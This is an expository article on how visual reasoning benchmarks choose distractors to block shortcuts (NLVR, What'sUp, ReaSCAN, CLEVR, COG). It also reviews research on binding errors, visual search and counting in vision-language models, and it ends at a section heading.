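Designers can remove many of these clues by showing the same objects in two arrangements that have different answers. Because both pictures contain the same objects, a system can't tell them apart by the number of objects or by which colours and shapes appear.

Suhr, Lewis and colleagues (2017), in *A Corpus of Natural Language for Visual Reasoning*, used this method for NLVR, in which a system must decide whether a sentence is true of a picture. Each picture has three boxes, each containing one to eight simple shapes. The generator makes two pictures independently, then makes a copy of each with its objects reshuffled among the boxes. A person looks at all four pictures and writes a sentence that is true of both originals and false of both copies.

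As *NLVR2 Visual Bias Analysis* (2019) explains, each picture that makes a sentence true has a counterpart with the same objects that makes the sentence false. The pairing is imperfect, because people who later checked the sentences changed 8.2% of the intended labels.

The method kept simple shortcuts from working. Always answering "true" was right 56.2% of the time on the public test set. A system given only the sentence scored 57.2%, one given only the picture scored 56.1%, and the best system given both scored 66.1%.

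But many NLVR sentences are about numbers as well as positions. Reshuffling keeps the total number of yellow squares the same but can change how many are in each box. Of 200 sentences that Suhr and colleagues analysed, 66% involved an exact number and 66% a spatial relation. A simple classifier that received a list of objects instead of pixels scored 68.0% on the development set, but only 57.7% when Suhr and colleagues removed its counting features. The test therefore requires both the image and the sentence, but not always a spatial relation.

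Early multimodal chatbots also did badly on NLVR. *A Surprising Failure?* (Wu, Brantley and Artzi, 2024) reports scores of 59.9% for GPT-4V and 49.9% for Gemini Pro, compared with 95.4% for people. An open model called IDEFICS scored 55.9%, but it answered "true" to 98% of the items, so we can learn almost nothing from its score about what it could see.

### What'sUp and its recent scores

In *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) applied the same idea to photographs. Their test, What'sUp, has 205 sets of four pictures. Each set shows the same two objects in four arrangements, such as a mug on, under, to the left of and to the right of a table. A model must choose from four captions that differ only in the preposition.

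In everyday photographs, mugs are usually on tables, so a model can guess the relation from the objects alone. Kamath and colleagues note that GPT-1, a language model that cannot see pictures, scored 27 percentage points above chance on the spatial questions in VALSE, an earlier test. In What'sUp, a model that always chooses "on" for a mug and a table is right once in each set of four, so it scores 25%, the chance level.

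What'sUp can also score related pictures together. A model gets a point for a pair if it is right about both of two opposite arrangements, and a point for a set if it is right about all four arrangements. Random guessing would get about 6% of the pairs and 0.4% of the sets. A model that always gives the same answer for the same two objects would score zero on both.

In 2023, the best of 18 models chose the right caption for 47.8% of the pictures, and many were close to 25%. People scored 100%. By January 2026 the test was almost saturated. Deng, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Space?*, report these scores:

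| Model | What'sUp accuracy |
|---|---|
| BLIP2-ITM, also tested in 2023 | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 98.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 99.4% |
| GPT-5 | 99.5% |

GPT-5 and the Qwen3 models score too high to be relying on which objects usually go together, but they could still be using absolute position. The photographers used a tripod and changed little between shots except the objects' positions. If the table stays in the middle of the frame, the mug's place in the picture is enough to tell whether it is to the left or right of the table.

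Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, ran stricter tests on ten open models. They swapped either two objects in the picture or the target and anchor in the question, and counted a pair as correct only if the model got both versions right. A model that gives the same answer to both versions therefore fails the pair. Given written descriptions of synthetic scenes, the language model inside LLaVA-1.5 scored 50% on single questions by nearly always answering "left" or "above", but 0% on pairs.

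Smaller gaps are harder to interpret. Pixtral-12B answered 84.5% of single What'sUp questions correctly, but when the same question was also tested with the objects swapped, it got both versions right only 70.3% of the time. If its errors on the two versions were unrelated, the expected paired score would be 0.845² = 71.4%. The observed score is close to that, so the drop isn't by itself evidence of a shortcut.

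Some of Song and colleagues' synthetic scenes also make absolute position less useful. Each of these scenes has three objects in a row or column, with a question for every ordered pair, six in all. In a row, the leftmost object is to the left of both others, and the rightmost is to the right of both, so the target's position is enough to answer four of the questions. The middle object is to the right of one neighbour and to the left of the other, so a system that ignores the anchor has to guess when the middle object is the target, and would average about 83% over all six questions. Five of the ten models, including Pixtral-12B, made no mistakes on the synthetic scenes, either on single questions or on pairs, so they must have used the anchor.

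## Choosing distractors so that every part of the question is needed

A question tests a condition only if ignoring that condition can change the answer. In "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?", the word "cube" matters only if an object that isn't a cube is also behind the cylinder and has a different color. So for each condition, the designer has to include a distractor that would lead to a different answer if that condition were ignored.

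A similar rule appeared earlier in research on programs that describe objects, where the scene is fixed and the program chooses the words. In *Computational Interpretations of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions*, Dale and Reiter (1995) let a program add a property to a description only if the property rules out at least one remaining distractor. In their example, the program has to distinguish a small black chihuahua from two other objects. "Dog" rules out one and "black" rules out the other, so the program stops at "the black dog". If it had tried size before colour, it would have produced "the small dog".

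"The small black dog" would be a poor test item for that scene. The other dog is neither small nor black, so it isn't a competing distractor, and a system could ignore either word and still find the right dog.

Sadler and Schlangen (2023) reversed the method in *Pento-DIARef* by choosing the scene to fit the words. Their boards hold 4 to 10 puzzle pieces in 12 shapes, 12 colours and 9 positions, and a model must produce the description that Dale and Reiter's method would give for a marked piece. When they filled the boards at random, colour alone identified the piece in about 84,000 examples, at least half of the set. This is roughly what chance predicts, since with 12 colours and 3 to 9 other pieces, there is about a 60% chance that none of the others shares the target's colour.

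For a second set, they chose the distractors to fit each kind of description. To make both words of "the blue T" necessary, they added blue pieces of other shapes and T-shaped pieces of other colours. Their best network got 91% of the test descriptions exactly right after training on these boards, but 29% after training on the random ones. The test boards also had chosen distractors, which favours training on such boards. But the networks trained on random boards mostly used a few kinds of description, as one would expect if they had rarely seen a board that required the others.

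Their recipe for three conditions is weaker. For "the blue T in the center", it requires a blue T elsewhere, a blue piece of another shape elsewhere, and at least one more piece. As the program adds colour, then shape, then position, each property rules out at least one piece. But someone who hears the whole phrase may need only "in the center", because the recipe doesn't require any other piece to be there. That is acceptable for a task of producing descriptions, but it would be a flaw in a test of understanding them. The boards couldn't hold a full set of competitors anyway, because each area has room for two pieces and the centre would need three: the target, a T of another colour, and a blue piece of another shape.

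### How ReaSCAN builds a scene

Wu and colleagues built ReaSCAN after auditing gSCAN. The task is the same as in gSCAN, to turn a command into moves on a grid, and ReaSCAN's grid is 6 by 6 cells. A command may describe only the target or add one or two relative clauses, which can require the target to share a row, column, colour, shape or size with another object, or to be inside a box.

Suppose the target is the object in the same column as a blue cylinder and in the same row as a small red circle. The generator proceeds as follows:

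1. It creates the objects in the command with the attributes stated, and picks the remaining attributes at random. The blue cylinder, for example, can be any size.
2. It places these objects at random, while making sure that the stated relations hold.
3. It adds attribute-based distractors. To do this, it changes one attribute in the command, such as "cylinder" to "circle", and adds whatever objects give the changed command a different target. A system that overlooks the word "cylinder" may then go to the wrong place.
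4. It adds isomorphism-based distractors, which fit the command after two of its objects have swapped attributes. Here the target would share a column with a red cylinder and a row with a small blue circle. These distractors catch a system that registers the words but not which of them belong together.
5. It adds relation-based distractors, which satisfy one clause but not the other. One object shares a column with the blue cylinder but is in the wrong row, and another has the right row but the wrong column.
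6. If one of these methods doesn't work for a particular command, it adds random distractors instead.
7. It checks that only one object fits the command. If several do, it discards the scene and generates a new one for the same command.

If the command includes "small" or "big", the generator also adds a distractor of a different size and uses only two sizes in that scene. No scene has more than 16 objects.

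The final check is necessary because competing distractors are designed to almost fit the command, so one chance alignment can create a second target. The generator represents the scene as a graph, with a node for each object and an edge for each relation, and the command as a smaller graph. It then searches the large graph for copies of the small one, which is called subgraph matching. Subgraph matching can be very slow in general, so Wu and colleagues wrote a version whose running time grows as nᵏ, where n is the number of objects and k the number of clauses. For 16 objects and two clauses, nᵏ is only 256.

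Subgraph matching guarantees a single right answer, but a system may not need every word to find it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that covering every change of attribute in a two-clause command could take more than 600 distractors, but the grid has only 36 cells. The generator therefore makes only a random selection of phrases necessary in each scene. It added relation-based distractors to almost every scene whose command had a clause, but attribute-based ones to only about 60% of the two-clause scenes. These figures are minimums because other objects may also act as distractors by chance.

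### What competing distractors revealed

Wu and colleagues tested two networks. The first, adapted from Ruis and colleagues' network for gSCAN, encodes the grid with a convolutional network. The second is a graph network, which treats each object as a node and uses the command to guide how information passes between nodes. They trained each network separately on each kind of scene in the table, and counted an answer as correct only if the whole sequence of moves was right.

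| Command | Distractors | Adapted gSCAN network | Graph network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relative clause | ReaSCAN's usual mix | 93.6% | 97.9% |
| One relative clause | ReaSCAN's usual mix | 61.3% | 97.2% |
| Two relative clauses | ReaSCAN's usual mix | 52.8% | 96.9% |
| Two relative clauses | random only | 89.8% | 98.0% |

Adding two clauses seems to lower the gSCAN network's score by less than 4 percentage points with random distractors, but lowers it by about 41 with competing distractors. The drop is probably smaller with random distractors because random objects seldom satisfy most of a long command, so the network can ignore part of the command and still find the target.

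Random distractors also hide most of the difference between the networks, which are 8 points apart on scenes with random distractors and 44 points apart on scenes with competing ones. The graph network scored 96.9% with competing distractors, so the commands were still answerable.

The gSCAN network's two-clause score is imprecise, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points over three runs. Each network was also trained and tested on the same kind of distractors, so the comparison shows how well a network learns from each kind of scene. It doesn't show how changing the distractors would affect a network that is already trained.

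In *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose* (2022), Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal confirmed that finding the target is the difficult part. Their Transformer averaged 82.2% on ReaSCAN's seven special test sets, which combine words or objects in ways that never occur in training. When they gave it the number of the target's cell, it scored 99.9% on all seven. Almost all its errors therefore came from finding the target, which the distractors are meant to test, rather than from planning the moves.

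Sikarwar and colleagues also list older results for the graph network. It scored 80.3% on gSCAN's red squares test, where more than a third of the items did not require both colour and shape, and 42.1% on ReaSCAN's version, where colour is always necessary. ReaSCAN's commands are also longer, so the distractors may not explain the whole drop. Sikarwar and colleagues' own model scored 93.1% on ReaSCAN's version. *NeSyCoCo* (Kamali, Barezi and Kordjamshidi, 2024) later reported the best results on ReaSCAN, using a language model to translate each command into a logical program.

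Sikarwar and colleagues found two flaws in ReaSCAN that no choice of distractors could fix. One occurs when an object sits in the top left corner of a box. ReaSCAN represents that cell by adding the object's code to the box's code, and the sum doesn't show which colour or size belongs to which. Storing the two codes separately raised accuracy from 72.7% to 86.0% on the test set that combines "same size as" with "inside of".

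The other flaw concerns nested clauses, as in "the green square that is in the same column as the red circle that is in the same row as a blue box". Training commands with two clauses always join them with "and", and both clauses describe the target, so no example shows that a second "that is" describes the circle instead. Sikarwar and colleagues' model treated the second "that is" like "and" about 93% of the time and scored 27.3%. After training on nested commands, it scored 85.6% on commands with one more level of nesting. So a scene can make a word necessary even when the model could not have learned the word's meaning from its training data.

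### The fewest distractors that will do

The 600 distractors cover every possible change of attribute, but far fewer are needed to make each condition matter once. *The Role of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions* compares the search for the shortest description to set cover, a standard problem in computer science. Each property rules out some distractors, and the chosen properties must together rule out all of them. Finding the shortest such description can be very slow, but a designer who already has the description only needs to drop each condition in turn and check whether the remaining ones still rule out every distractor.

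A condition is necessary when it alone rules out at least one distractor. If a question uses k conditions to pick out the target, the scene needs at least k distractors to make them all necessary. Two conditions can't share one. For "small sphere", an object that fails only "small" is still a sphere, so another object is needed to fail only "sphere". The anchor can occasionally be one of the distractors. In "the cube left of the blue cube", the anchor is also a cube, so a system that ignores the relation could choose it.

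A word that describes the anchor, such as "blue" in "the blue cube", matters only if the scene also contains a cube of another colour and using that cube as the anchor leads to an object that the correct reading excludes.

"What material is the small sphere left of the blue cube?" has five conditions: "small", "sphere", "left of", "blue" and "cube". The following scene makes all of them necessary. From left to right, it contains:

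1. a small metal cylinder
2. a large metal sphere
3. a small rubber sphere, which is the target
4. a blue cube, which is the anchor
5. a small metal sphere
6. a red cube
7. a blue cylinder

Nothing else is blue. The last column shows how often a system would be right if it ignored one condition and guessed evenly among the objects that still fit. If two objects could be the anchor, the system would choose one of them first.

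| Condition ignored | What the system looks for | What it can find | Chance of answering "rubber" |
|---|---|---|---|
| small | a sphere left of the blue cube | the target or the large metal sphere | 50% |
| sphere | a small object left of the blue cube | the target or the metal cylinder | 50% |
| left of | a small sphere | the target or the small metal sphere | 50% |
| blue | a small sphere left of a cube | the target, or the small metal sphere if it starts from the red cube | 75% |
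| cube | a small sphere left of something blue | the target, or the small metal sphere if it starts from the blue cylinder | 75% |

Each time, "rubber" stops being the only possible answer. With a single competitor, however, a system can still guess correctly. A system that ignores one of the target's conditions is right with probability 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of competitors for that condition, so two more large metal spheres on the left would lower the first figure from 50% to 25%. A system that confuses left with right picks the small metal sphere and is always wrong.

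This question needs at least seven objects. The metal cylinder, the large sphere and the small metal sphere each fail a different condition on the target, so they must be three separate objects. The red cube and the blue cylinder must be to the right of the small metal sphere, so that a system starting from either one would find it. They therefore can't replace the metal cylinder or the large sphere, which must be to the left of the blue cube.

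Five objects would be enough if dropping a word only had to make the question ambiguous. From left to right, they could be a small red metal cube, a large blue metal sphere, the target rubber sphere, the blue cube and a small metal sphere. "The cube" and "the blue thing" would then each fit two objects. But neither the red cube nor the blue sphere has a small sphere to its left, so a system that ignored "blue" or "cube" would find either the target or nothing, and could still answer correctly whenever it found something.

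A scene of three objects, CLEVR's smallest, has only one distractor, which can make at most one of the five conditions matter. Larger scenes help only if they happen to contain the right distractors. In a ten-object scene with random attributes and positions, and with the blue cube halfway across, there is about a 30% chance that at least one of the eight distractors is a large metal sphere to the left of the cube. CLEVR's scenes are generated before its questions, and each scene has about ten questions, so the distractors can't be tailored to each one.

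### Clues that remain

Even the seven-object scene contains a clue to the answer. Each competitor must have a different material from the target, and CLEVR has only two materials, so the small cylinder and the two other spheres must all be metal. If a generator picked the materials of the two cubes and the blue cylinder at random, rubber would be the rarer material in seven scenes out of eight. A system could learn to name the rarer material and ignore the question. The materials of the cubes and the blue cylinder don't affect the answer, so the designer can choose them deliberately to prevent this.

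Another shortcut remains however many distractors the designer adds. If exactly one small sphere is left of the blue cube, it must also be the leftmost small sphere in the scene, so a system can ignore the cube and choose the leftmost small sphere.

A second relation can remove this clue. If both relations in "the small sphere left of the blue cube and right of the green cylinder" are necessary, the target lies between other small spheres, so it is neither the leftmost nor the rightmost. But the longer question adds an anchor and three conditions, "right of", "green" and "cylinder". Each condition needs its own distractor, which brings the minimum to eleven objects, one more than CLEVR's largest scenes contain.

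If the second relation is "in front of" instead, nine objects can be enough. A green cube can then serve as the wrong anchor for a system that ignores either "blue" or "cylinder", and a blue cylinder can do the same for a system that ignores either "cube" or "green". When both relations run from left to right, each of these objects would have to be at both ends of the scene.

### Deleting words from descriptions of photographs

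In *Ref-Adv*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar deletion test on photographs, where a model has to draw a box around the object described. They looked for pictures with hard distractors, their term for objects of the target's category that match part of the description. A designer working with photographs has to find such objects rather than add them. Only 18.7% of the descriptions that a language model wrote for these pictures passed a check by three people.

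Dong and colleagues then removed one random detail from each description. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's accuracy fell from 58.3% to 51.9% on Ref-Adv, and from 92.7% to 88.0% on RefCOCO, an older test with shorter descriptions. They conclude that Ref-Adv has far fewer shortcuts. But the difference is modest, since the model kept 89% of its accuracy on Ref-Adv and 95% on RefCOCO. If every detail had been as necessary as "small" is in the seven-object scene, accuracy should have fallen by about half.

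Shuffling the words had a larger effect, lowering the model's accuracy by 16.8 points on Ref-Adv and 9.9 on RefCOCO. When the description was just "the one", the model found the target 35.1% of the time on RefCOCO, compared with 21.4% on Ref-Adv. Some of RefCOCO's high scores therefore come from clues in the pictures or from familiarity with them.

### Building the scene from the answer

A generator can also test different conditions in different scenes. *A Dataset and Architecture for Visual Reasoning with a Working Memory* (Yang, Ganichev and colleagues, 2018) partly does this with its COG dataset, where a system sees a sequence of simple pictures and may have to remember objects from earlier ones.

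COG's generator picks the answer first, which lets it keep the possible answers nearly balanced. It then works backwards through the steps of the question and through the pictures, determining at each step which objects would produce the required result. If a step has to find a red circle, for example, the generator adds one only if the scene has none.

If a step must find no red circle, the generator adds a red object that isn't a circle or a circle that isn't red. Yang and colleagues explain that this keeps a network from solving some tasks by counting objects, and encourages it to use every attribute in the question. After placing the objects the task needs, the generator can add random distractors. It draws their number between one and a chosen maximum, then deletes any distractors that would interfere with the task.

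A picture with one near miss tests only one of the two conditions. But if half the near misses in the set are red and half are circles, the set tests both. Small scenes can therefore cover all the conditions between them, which avoids the lower limit on objects, although a correct answer to any single item shows less. COG's rule also applies only when a step should find nothing. If there is a red circle to find, the other objects may include no near miss.

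COG has a setting for the maximum number of distractors, which is one in the standard version and ten in the hardest version Yang and colleagues propose. Their best network scored 93.7% on the standard version. Accuracy dropped substantially as they raised the maximum, but doubling the number of pictures had no clear effect. The extra distractors are random, so raising the maximum both adds objects to look at and makes near misses more likely. The drop alone can't show which matters more.

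*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) controls the number of distractors separately from their similarity to the target, so the distractors can be made more similar without adding objects. Its scenes have between 2 and 40 distractors. A second setting fixes the share that match the target in either colour or shape but not both, and the rest match it in neither. With 16 distractors, for example, the number that match in one feature can be 0, 4, 8, 12 or 16.

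## Why more objects make recognition harder

Each distractor that makes a condition necessary also adds an object for the system to recognise. In the seven-object scene for "What material is the small sphere left of the blue cube?", the system has to match each object with its own colour, shape, size and position before it can use the relation. Mistakes at this stage become more common as objects are added, but only partly because of their number.

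### The binding problem

The binding problem is the difficulty of keeping each object's colour, shape and position together when a system represents several objects at once with the same internal resources. Suppose a network has one set of signals for colours and another for shapes. A green square and a red circle switch on the signals for green, red, square and circle. A red square and a green circle would switch on the same four, so something else has to record which colour goes with which shape.

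A system could avoid mixing objects up by using a separate signal for every combination of features. For CLEVR's objects, this would take 96 signals instead of 15 for the individual shapes, sizes, materials and colours, and what the system learnt about red cubes would not carry over to red spheres. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, argue that vision-language models use the same signals for different objects, which helps them generalise but also means they can mix objects up.

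Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, found support for this inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They showed the model single letters in four shapes and four colours and compared its internal representations. Letters that shared a colour or a shape had partly similar representations, as expected if the model reuses signals. The pattern of similarities correlated at 0.93 with the pattern expected from reused signals and at 0.63 with the pattern expected from separate signals.

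People make binding errors too when they have to be quick. After a brief look at a green square and a red circle, they sometimes report a red square, an error psychologists call an illusory conjunction. With more time, people avoid this error by attending to one object after another.

Visual search experiments measure how long people take to decide whether a target is present among distractors. A red T among black Ts stands out at once, however many black Ts there are, because nothing else is red. A red T among black Ts and red Ls can be identified only by its combination of colour and shape, so each added distractor slows the search.

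*Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) compares models with an earlier set of human data. In those data, each extra item added about 9 milliseconds to a search for a combination of features when the target was present and about 26 milliseconds when it was absent, since a correct "no" requires ruling out every object. People were right about 98% of the time, so the extra items slowed people down without making them less accurate.

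### Search and counting in 2024

Campbell and colleagues tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on both kinds of search, using 1,000 flat pictures and 1,000 CLEVR-style scenes for each. Each image had 4 to 50 distractors, and half also had a target. In the CLEVR-style scenes, the target was a red sphere. The distractors were all green spheres in the easy search and a mixture of green spheres and red cubes in the hard one.

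When the target had a unique colour, all four models were right every time, even with 50 distractors, so a large number of objects was not enough to cause errors. The models made errors when some distractors shared the target's colour and others its shape, so that only the combination identified it. Accuracy was then about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number rose. Prompting the models to describe each object before answering didn't prevent these errors.

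The counting test used pictures of 1 to 20 objects. Accuracy was very high up to five objects and dropped sharply at six. People judging a number at a glance have a similar limit, between four and six. Campbell and colleagues also asked four image generators to draw one to ten animals or food items. The generators were also accurate for small numbers and much less accurate from six upward.

The models counted best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference between the overlapping representations of similar objects. When the objects are identical, the models can't assign one object's colour to another's shape by mistake, so the errors presumably come from losing track of which positions hold an object.

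### Feature triplets

Campbell and colleagues then measured similarity more directly by counting feature triplets. A feature triplet is a set of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different feature. A red cube, a red sphere and a blue sphere form a triplet, because the first two are red and the last two are spheres. A system that mixes up these objects' features might report a blue cube.

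Scenes with the same number of objects can have different numbers of triplets:

| Scene | Feature triplets | What a system might wrongly report |
|---|---|---|
| red cube, red sphere, blue cylinder, green cylinder | 0 | – |
| red cube, red sphere, blue sphere, green cylinder | 1 | a blue cube |
| red cube, red sphere, blue sphere, blue cylinder | 2 | a blue cube or a red cylinder |

The first scene has two red objects and two cylinders, but no triplet, because no object belongs to both pairs. In the last scene, the second triplet consists of the two spheres and the blue cylinder.

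The number of triplets grows quickly with the number of objects. A scene of n objects contains n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 sets of three, which is 1 set for three objects and 120 for ten. If each object's colour and shape are chosen at random from CLEVR's eight colours and three shapes, a given set has a 7/36 chance, or about 19%, of being a triplet. A three-object scene therefore has 0.2 triplets on average, and a ten-object scene has about 23. The number of ordered pairs grows only fifteenfold from three objects to ten.

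To test whether triplets predict errors, Campbell and colleagues asked the four models to list the colour and shape of every object in a scene. The flat scenes had 10 to 15 objects and the 3D scenes 8 to 12. The score was the number of changes needed to correct the model's list. Errors rose with the number of objects, and scenes with the most triplets had the most errors. The image generators showed the same pattern when drawing such scenes from a description.

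Campbell and colleagues varied the number of triplets in a scene by changing how varied the colours and shapes were, so scenes with many triplets also had less variety overall. The result is good evidence that similarity between objects makes recognition harder, as their number does, but weaker evidence that triplets are the kind of similarity responsible.

### Recognition errors that look like reasoning errors

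Binding errors can make a model look worse at relations than it is. Campbell and colleagues showed this with 200 analogy problems, each with three pairs of coloured shapes. For example, if the objects in the first pair match in shape but not in colour, the model has to choose which of the other two pairs also matches in shape but not in colour. Guessing would be right half the time.

In one condition, the model saw all three pairs in a single picture. In the other, it saw each pair in a separate picture, which left fewer objects to mix up at once. Campbell and colleagues also asked the models to judge single relations, such as whether two objects had the same colour, and to list all the features. The table gives accuracy in percentages, first with one picture and then with three:

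| Model | Choosing the matching pair | Judging one relation | Listing all the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 91 → 99 | 80 → 91 | 85 → 100 |
| GPT-4o | 99 → 100 | 88 → 98 | 97 → 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 → 100 | 92 → 99 | 100 → 100 |
| Gemini Ultra 1.5 | 56 → 60 | 84 → 89 | 100 → 100 |

GPT-4V listed the features correctly only 85% of the time when the objects appeared together in a single picture. Splitting the picture removed those errors and nearly all the model's errors on the analogies. The analogy errors had come mostly from difficulty seeing several objects at once, but someone who saw only the first analogy score might have blamed the model's reasoning.

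Gemini is an exception to this explanation. It listed every feature correctly even with a single picture, but it chose the right pair only slightly more often than chance, and splitting the picture barely helped. Its difficulty seems to have come after recognition. Separate pictures also show which objects belong together, so some of the other models' improvement may have come from that rather than from better binding.

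### Why useful distractors are easy to confuse

A competing distractor satisfies every condition but one, so it resembles the object the question describes. In the seven-object scene, the red cube, blue cube and blue cylinder form a feature triplet, because the blue cube shares its shape with the red cube and its color with the cylinder. The small cylinder, small rubber sphere and large sphere form another, because the small sphere shares its size with the cylinder and its shape with the large sphere.

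When a question describes an object by two attributes and both are necessary, the scene must contain one distractor that shares only the first attribute and another that shares only the second. These distractors and the target form a triplet. A designer can remove the triplet only by letting a system ignore one of the attributes. The scenes that best test whether a system uses the whole question therefore also carry a risk of binding errors.

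Haputhanthri and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B scenes with one target and 49 distractors. About a third of the distractors shared the target's colour, a third shared its shape and a third shared neither. The model's attention, a measure of how much it uses each part of the picture, went mainly to distractors that shared the target's colour or shape.

But distractors that share nothing with the target can also make recognition harder. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Attention?*, gave the same searches to 1,250 people and three small Google models from 2025, with 4 to 256 objects in each picture. The target was a yellow square, or a yellow cube in the 3D version. When only the target was yellow, the models made errors in less than 5% of cases at every object count.

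In a harder search, the distractors were yellow circles and blue squares. Zhang and colleagues then replaced about a third of them with blue circles, which have neither the target's colour nor its shape. In scenes with 128 objects, this reduced the number of distractors that shared a colour or shape with the target from 127 to 85. Even so, the change made the search harder for the models, though not for people. The models' error rate reached 40–50% in large scenes.

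Many of these errors occurred because the models tended to answer that the target was present, so they don't show that the models mistook a blue circle for a yellow square. But a distractor can evidently affect recognition even when it doesn't change the correct answer. Across all the searches, the models' error rates had a correlation of 0.82 with people's.

Variety has mixed effects on counting. The models Campbell and colleagues tested counted varied objects better than identical ones, but according to *SITUATE* (2026), Guo and colleagues found in 2025 that models were poor at counting up to 20 objects once a picture mixed several shapes. The best model they tested, in a group that included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 60% of the time.

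### Adding lines to the picture

If models make mistakes because they process many objects at once, making them work through a scene in parts should help. In *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning*, Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) tried this by drawing three horizontal lines across each picture to divide it into four numbered rows, and prompting the model to scan the rows in order.

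The search tests used scenes of 20 to 50 objects and were scored by the harmonic mean 2ab/(a + b), where a is accuracy when the target is present and b is accuracy when it is absent. A model that always answers "no" therefore scores zero. On flat pictures, the lines raised GPT-4o's average from 0.48 to 0.73 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 0.34 to 0.66. On 3D scenes, they raised GPT-4o's average only from 0.91 to 0.93.

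The lines also helped with relations, though less. On four-option questions about the relative position of two objects, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 43% to 52.5% on flat pictures and from 64% to 68.5% on 3D scenes. Llama 4's accuracy fell by two points on the flat pictures and rose by 3.5 on the 3D scenes. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step, without adding lines, worked less well on all the tasks.

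GPT-4o's average accuracy at counting 10 to 20 objects in 2D images rose from 12% to 39% when Izadi and colleagues added lines and row numbers to the images. In a smaller comparison, most of the gain disappeared when they kept the lines but removed the numbers.

Qwen2.5-VL's counting scores suggest that some of the improvement didn't come from real counting. With the lines, it gave the right count for 45% of pictures with 12 objects, 59% with 16 and 77% with 20, but 13% with 14 and 10% with 18. 12, 16 and 20 are multiples of four, and the pictures had four rows. A model that assumed every row had the same number of objects would produce this pattern, although that assumption wouldn't explain the score of 41% on pictures with 10 objects.

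### Training models to point

Haputhanthri and colleagues trained models to go through the objects one at a time, writing each object's coordinates and then its shape and colour, before giving an answer. They trained other copies of the same models to answer directly.

In the counting test, the training pictures had 5 to 10 objects and the test pictures had 11 to 15. The version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that pointed to objects still counted well, while the version that answered directly fell to 0% accuracy. This contrast probably exaggerates the difference in how well the two versions could recognize objects. The direct version never had to give an answer above ten in training, whereas the pointing version numbered the objects as it went and could continue the list past ten.

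The search test avoids this problem because the answer is always yes or no. Haputhanthri and colleagues trained the models on 50-object scenes with at most one target and tested them on scenes with up to 50 targets. More targets should make the search easier, but only the pointing version handled them well. The direct version had apparently learnt some regularity in the training pictures instead of how to search. After training, the pointing version also attended much less to distractors.

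The models counted less well when Haputhanthri and colleagues replaced the coordinates with dots or put them after each object's description. Giving the coordinates first seems to help a model tie an object's colour and shape to one place.

Pointing is less useful to models without this training. Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, let nine models place numbered tags on a picture, look at the result and add any missing tags. On pictures of dots, this raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's counting accuracy from 36% to 50% but lowered GPT-5 mini's from 48% to 18%. Even GPT-5 mini's successful tags were typically off by about 4% of the picture's width, compared with 0.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. A model that can't point accurately adds tags to empty space and leaves objects untagged.

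### What models could handle in 2026

The models that Campbell and colleagues tested are now out of date. Wick used newer models to repeat the search for a red T among black Ts and red Ls. With 32 letters, GPT-4o was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were right 98% of the time.

GPT-5.5 seems to handle added letters by generating more reasoning text before it answers. This text grew by about five tokens for each added letter when the target was present, but its length hardly changed when the target had a unique colour. Blurring the letters slightly didn't make the reasoning longer, so the extra tokens probably come from the search rather than from trouble making out small shapes.

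Both models also did well without colour cues. They found a black T among 31 black Ls at least 96% of the time, and counted one to four Ts among up to 32 letters with 97% and 99% accuracy. But Claude failed on a task that is easy for people. Asked whether any bar was tilted in Wick's images of only vertical bars, it answered correctly in 51 of 100 cases. GPT-5.5 was right every time, with much more reasoning. Claude could choose how long to reason and reasoned very little, so its failure may be due more to too little reasoning than to an inability to see the bars.

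Counting still separates models sharply. Jia and colleagues measured each model's counting range, the largest number of dots up to which it gives the exact number at least 80% of the time. They also tested the models on photographs of 8 to 80 objects:

| Model | Counting range for dots | Exact counts on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 24% |
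| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 12% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 | 11% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 | 14% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 22% |

Some of these ranges are very uncertain. The 95% interval is 6 to 50 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 3 to 20 for Grok 4.20. The models also ran at a low reasoning setting where they had one, which may understate what they can do.

The strongest models can count far more simple, separate objects than the ten in CLEVR's largest scenes, while several smaller ones become unreliable within CLEVR's range. Gemini 3.7 Flash also counted red discs correctly in all 16 pictures that included an equal number of blue discs as distractors, with up to 30 of each color. GPT-5 mini was right on half of them.

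Models still struggle with dense, realistic scenes. In *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?*, Mundra, Mondal and colleagues (2026) built a test in which each target, such as one bottle on shelves full of bottles, appears with an average of 47.7 other objects of its kind, compared with 1.74 in CLEVR. Models including GPT-5 and Gemini had to find an object from a long description and report one of its attributes. The best score on real photographs was about 53%. The best counting score, on a scale that gives credit for near misses, was about 57%.

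Mundra and colleagues then marked the target in the picture, so the models no longer had to find it from the description. Accuracy on the attribute questions rose by about 15.5 percentage points on average. Greying out or painting over other objects also improved the results, so similar objects nearby were still part of the difficulty.

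## What happens when irrelevant objects are added to a fixed question

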